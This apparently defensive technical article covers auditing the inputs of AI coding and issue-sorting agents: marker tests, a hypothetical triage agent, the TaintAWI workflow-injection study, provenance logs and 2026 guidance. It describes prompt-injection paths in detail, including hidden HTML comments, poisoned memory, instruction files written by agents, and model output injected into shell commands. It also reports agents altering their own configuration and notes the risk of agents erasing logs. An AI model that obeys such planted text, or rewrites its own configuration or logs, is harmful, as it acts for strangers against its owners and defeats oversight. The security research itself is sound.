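Li and colleagues used a language model to search each harness's source code and found 463 candidate sources. They set aside 161, mostly because nobody could freely change their content, and confirmed 282 of the rest in test runs.

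| Kind of source | Confirmed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 97 | Settings that contain instructions or name more files to load |
| Tools, skills and other add-ons | 79 | Their names and descriptions |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, saved notes |
| Environment | 38 | File names, Git status, recent commit messages |

An audit can easily overlook text that an agent takes from its environment. When the tested version of Claude Code started in a Git project, it added the five most recent commit messages to the system message. Gemini CLI added the names of files and folders. A maintainer who reads a contributor's code carefully but skips the commit messages would miss text that the model receives.

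About 65 percent of the confirmed sources entered the context window in the system role, the highest rank. The same kind of file can rank differently in different harnesses. Project instruction files had the user role in Codex and Claude Code but the system role in Cline and OpenClaw, so an owner who switches harnesses needs a new audit.

### Tests with planted markers

To confirm a source, Li and colleagues planted a marker in it. A marker is a random string that asks for nothing, so it is harmless if the model reads it. The test has four steps:

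1. Put a different marker in each candidate source.
2. Start the agent with an ordinary request, such as "hello", and record what the harness sends to the model.
3. Search the recording for each marker. The message that contains it shows which role the harness gave the source.
4. Start the agent again in the same folder and once in a different folder. A marker that appears in all three recordings comes from a source that affects every project. If it appears only in the two recordings from the first folder, the source belongs to that project.

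Ordinary software compares the strings, so a model can't invent a match. The search for candidates is less reliable. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing by hand the sources that feed Codex and Gemini CLI. Their automated search found 28 of the 30 sources for Codex and 38 of the 42 for Gemini CLI.

The owner of an issue-sorting agent can run the same test on a copy of the project. Markers can go in places such as an issue's visible text, an HTML comment below it, the issue template and a comment on an older issue. If the marker from the HTML comment appears in the recording, the model is receiving text that a reviewer can't see on the page. Searching the agent's memory and caches the next day shows where copies remain. A missing marker is weaker evidence, because a model writing a summary may drop a meaningless string but keep a plausible sentence from the same issue.

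Markers show where text arrives, but not whether the agent would act on it. To test that, Li and colleagues planted harmless instructions, such as one to add a tag to the answer. They checked whether the text could move from one source to another that had a higher role or lasted longer. For example, a tool result might lead the agent to write an instruction file that the harness loads in the next session. Of the 1,761 combinations of sources they tested with GPT-5.5, the text reached the new source in 1,315, and the agent then followed it in 1,034.

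The results show that an audit has to include every file that the agent can write and the harness can load. In auto-approve mode, 10 of the 12 agents could change their own configuration. Some combinations started from files that strangers can't normally change, so the results don't measure how often an outside attacker would succeed.

### The issue-sorting agent, source by source

A hypothetical project has an issue-sorting agent with a looser set-up than GitHub Next's, closer to the one Cline used. Opening an issue starts the workflow. The agent can run shell commands, open web pages, add labels and post comments, and its memory lasts between runs. Its job shares a build cache with the job that publishes the project's software.

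Two of the audit's questions have the same answer for every source. Anyone with an account can start a run by posting an issue, so an attacker never has to wait for one. All the text also shares one context window, so any of it can influence any of the agent's tools. The other answers vary:

| Source | Who can write to it | When it enters | Does a reviewer see the same text? | Where copies remain | Decision |
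|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New issue | Anyone with an account | At the start | No, the page hides HTML comments | Memory notes | Accept, but limit the sinks |
| Older issues and comments | Anyone with an account | When the agent looks them up | No, for the same reason | Memory notes | Filter by author |
| Issue template | Contributors, if a maintainer accepts the change | Inside each issue that uses it | Only in the template file | Every issue made from it | Accept, after review of the raw file |
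| Tool descriptions | GitHub | At the start and at each refresh | Usually not | The client's cached tool list | Accept, with pinned definitions |
| AGENTS.md | Contributors, if a maintainer accepts the change | At the start | Yes, in the list of changes | The repository | Accept from the default branch only |
| Code, file names and commit messages | Contributors, if a maintainer accepts the change | At the start or when the agent opens a file | Yes, but reviewers may skip commit messages | The repository | Accept |
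| Web pages | The owner of any site | When the agent opens one | Not reliably | Memory notes | Remove |
| Memory notes | The agent, using anything it has read | At the start | Rarely | Memory, until someone deletes them | Remove |
| Build cache | Any workflow on the default branch, including this one | When the agent reads or runs a restored file | No | The cache, until GitHub deletes the entry | Isolate from the publishing job |

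Removing web pages and memory does little harm because the agent can do its job without them. But the agent has to read new issues, so protection against them has to come from limits on what it can do after reading them.

#### The change that cuts the most paths

Four of these sources can contain text that no maintainer has approved: new issues, older issues and comments, web pages, and memory notes. Text from each could lead the agent to run an attacker's command, alter the build cache or send data to an outside address. That makes 12 dangerous paths (4 × 3). The next table compares changes, each made on its own.

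| Change | Paths cut | Paths left | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the issue's number in the task instead of its text | 0 | 12 | The agent still fetches the text with a tool |
| Remove the web tool | 0 | 12 | The shell can still open pages and send data |
| Turn off memory | 3 | 9 | One source disappears |
| Admit issues and comments only from trusted authors | 6 | 6 | Two sources disappear, but the agent can't sort strangers' reports |
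| Remove the shell | 8 | 4 | Only the web tool can still send data out |

Removing the shell cuts the most paths, and the agent doesn't need a shell to read an issue and choose a label. Removing the web tool then cuts the last four paths, though it would have cut none while the agent still had the shell.

The count weights every path equally, which is crude. Weighting the paths by harm would favour the same change, because an altered build cache could reach everyone who installs the project's software. The count also leaves out labels and comments, which a stranger could still influence. A public comment could leak any secret the agent can read, so the owner should keep secrets out of the agent's environment.

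### Automated audits of workflows

Software can do part of this work. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues looked for dangerous paths in public workflows that use AI. Many of these workflows call an "action", a ready-made component that runs as one step.

The program TaintAWI uses taint analysis. It marks as tainted every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, and follows that value through the workflow. If tainted text can reach a sink, the program looks for a guard, such as a rule that only maintainers can start the job. It reports any path that no guard blocks. An instruction telling the model to ignore injections doesn't count as a guard, because the model reads it along with the attack.

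#### Two patterns

The study describes two patterns. In prompt-to-agent injection, an outsider's text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences a model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. The workflow that labelled issues in OpenAI's Codex repository had both:

1. Someone opened an issue. A setting let any user start the agent.
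2. The workflow pasted the issue's title and body into Codex's prompt, which created the prompt-to-agent path.
3. Codex returned a list of labels. TaintAWI treats such an answer as tainted even if it copies no words from the issue, because the issue may have influenced it.
4. A script in a separate job read the list and applied the labels, which completed the prompt-to-script path.

In the prompt-to-script pattern, even a model with no tools can be dangerous. GitHub offered a template for a workflow that used a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary directly into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early and let the rest run as a command. The fault is the same as in SQL injection, except that the attacker must first get the model to output the text. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI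 reported still used the old version.

Checking a model's output works only if the check covers every field. In Google's example workflow for sorting issues with Gemini, the script checked the proposed labels but not the issue numbers, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows were copied or adapted from the example, which Google has since updated.

#### Results

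| Stage | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Workflows that call at least one of the catalogued AI actions | 13,392 |
| Have a path from outsiders' text to a sink | 881 |
| Reported because no effective guard blocks the path | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |

Of the confirmed cases, 419 had a prompt-to-script path, 103 had a prompt-to-agent path, and 26 of these had both. Issue titles and bodies were a source in 429 cases. The community had already reported 153 cases that remained unfixed. The researchers formally reported 85 of the others and received 26 replies, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

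Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that the researchers analysed let a workflow's owner control who may call them. The situation is slightly better than that figure suggests, because 301 of the 1,033 turned out not to use a language model, and Anthropic's action, which offers such a control, appears in 39 percent of the workflows. However, an owner can switch the control off, as the Codex workflow's owner did by allowing every user. GitHub's `ai-inference` action has no such control and was involved in 393 of the 496 confirmed cases.

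Most of the effective guards came with the action. Of the 881 workflows with a path, 335 had an effective guard in the action's settings, while 56 had one that the workflow's author had added. Safe defaults in a few popular actions would therefore probably help more than advice to thousands of maintainers.

#### What 95.6 percent precision leaves unknown

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 496 / 519, or 95.6 percent. It gives no information about vulnerable workflows that the program failed to report. Measuring those requires recall:

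recall = confirmed cases / (confirmed cases + missed cases)

Nobody knows how many cases TaintAWI missed, because no complete list of vulnerable workflows exists. To get some idea, the researchers ran four other scanners. For each one, they checked by hand 100 alerts that TaintAWI had not raised. Thirteen of the 400 alerts were real.

The four scanners produced roughly 5,800 such alerts. If about 3 percent of those were real, TaintAWI missed nearly 190 cases and its recall was about 73 percent. Recall would be higher if several scanners flagged the same workflows, and lower if all five tools missed some vulnerable workflows, which the sample can't show.

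The set of workflows is also limited to public ones that call an action from the researchers' catalogue, so it leaves out those that start an agent only with an ordinary command. "Confirmed" means the researchers judged the path open to an attacker. They did not measure how often each model would follow a planted instruction.

#### Using a scanner in practice

TaintAWI analysed all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes, so a project could run such a check on every change. Similar tools cover agents outside GitHub workflows. *Agent Audit* (2026) scans an agent's code and its MCP configuration, and can run automatically when developers change either. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) presents a tool that traces what sensitive actions in an agent's source code depend on.

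A scanner can miss a source that still feeds the agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues advise workflow authors to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the text out of the maintainers' instructions, and GitHub's integrity filter may be able to check it. But the model still reads text written by a stranger, and a scanner that examines only the workflow file may no longer find a path from the issue to the agent. The issue should therefore stay on the owner's list of sources.

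### Run logs and origin records

Scanning the code reveals what could happen, but finding out what did happen requires a log. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* suggests recording how the harness builds each prompt, along with tool arguments, memory writes, permission decisions, network destinations and file access. For every piece of outside text, the log should also record the address, author, time and exact version the agent read.

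The exact version of the text an agent read matters because attackers can edit the text afterward, as someone did with the suspicious issue in the Cline case. A project that logs its agent's input would already have the original.

#### Tracing an action back to its source

With a complete log, an investigator can start from a harmful action and work backwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, automated this with a program called NeuroTaint, which handles three situations that a search for copied words would miss:

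| Situation | Example | How NeuroTaint finds the link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites the text | Details from a web page appear in a report in new words | It compares the meaning of the page and the report |
| The text changes a decision without appearing in the result | A search result says that all findings must go to a certain address, and the agent switches tools | It replaces the search result with neutral text and tests whether the action would still happen |
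| The agent uses the text in a later session | A note saved on Monday shapes a report on Thursday | It stores the origin with the note and recovers it when the agent reads the note |

On 400 test scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1 percent and a recall of 93.5 percent. The researchers could measure recall because they knew which scenarios contained a link. They designed the scenarios around these three situations, so the program may do less well on real logs. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it helps an investigator find every affected action but doesn't stop the first one.

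#### What a log can't prove

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on agent logs and related records, and distinguishes text that influenced an action from evidence that justified it. If a false memory causes an agent to make a payment, a perfect log would show that the memory led to the payment, but not whether the money was owed.

Logs also need protection from the agent itself, because an attacker who controls an agent with write access to its log could remove the evidence. The survey found few reports of logs designed to reveal tampering, and no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain of records.

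### Official guidance in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most direct official advice on agents' inputs. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 1 May, according to a notice from CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved. It recommends that agents consider the trust level of data sources, and that developers apply controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. It also recommends logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved, and denying agents write access to those logs.

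The agencies also explain that such logs are hard to use because long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make them huge, repetitive and loosely structured. An owner can reduce the volume by storing each document once and referring to it by its hash, as long as the stored copy remains available.

Under the guidance, owners should keep a registry of third-party components. Li and colleagues propose an equivalent for text, a "context manifest" in which each vendor would list every source its harness can load, along with each source's role and scope. This would save owners much of the work in the procedure's second step, though they would still need to test whether the manifest was complete. In general, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, which is stricter than current practice.

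The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has the most specific advice for GitHub workflows. It advises maintainers to give an AI assistant only the tools it needs, turn off caching in publishing jobs, and scan workflows on every relevant change and on a schedule. It also recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run on any outside contributor's pull request. Requiring approval only for first-time contributors is weaker, because an attacker can submit a harmless typo fix first. This setting covers only pull requests, so a stranger could still start the sorting agent by opening an issue.

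GitHub's CodeQL, one of the scanners that OWASP recommends, found only 76 of the 496 confirmed cases in the workflow study, even after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts. The comparison favours TaintAWI, because the 496 cases came from its own reports. Still, CodeQL found none of the prompt-to-script cases as such, so a project that relies on it should manually check any script that uses a model's answer.

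*2. Input threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, advises owners to log a model's inputs and outputs so that they can reconstruct incidents. Another OWASP project, Agent Memory Guard, is free software that checks everything an agent writes to or reads from its memory, according to Help Net Security.

The US standards agency, NIST, has less to offer so far. It plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to agents, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. On the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, both were still only proposed use cases in October 2026. The only outline NIST had released was for predictive AI. (The project had "AI Systems" in its name until an executive order in September told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead.)

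### What an audit misses

#### Sources chosen at run time

An audit can list the tool that opens web pages, but not the pages the tool will open later. The owner therefore has to judge the tool by the least trustworthy page it could reach, or restrict it to a short list of sites. Harnesses can also load new sources during a run. When the tested version of Claude Code opened a file in a new folder, it loaded any CLAUDE.md there, even if the folder came from a downloaded archive. A marker test that never opens a file in such a folder would not reveal this.

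#### Indirect authors

The account that posts a text may not be its author. Dependabot, for example, quotes release notes that other people wrote. The auditor should therefore trace the text from each source back to whoever wrote it, which can take several steps. A customer's email might become an issue, then part of an agent's summary, and finally a memory note that lists only the agent as its author. If the harness kept no record of the earlier steps, the auditor has to treat the note as untrusted.

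#### Content changed after the check

An attacker can change a pull request between a maintainer's approval and the start of the workflow. OWASP therefore recommends that the approval name an exact commit, a fixed version of the code, and that the workflow download only that version. Pinning a tool description follows the same principle.

OWASP also suggests having workflows start when a label is added, since only people with write access can add one. This safeguard fails if the issue-sorting agent can add the label too, because a stranger could then start the workflow by influencing the agent.

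Some sources, such as issues and web pages, have no fixed version that an owner can approve. The harness can save their text when it first arrives and use that copy for both the check and the task. This ensures that the agent acts on the same text that passed the check, though it may miss a legitimate correction made later.
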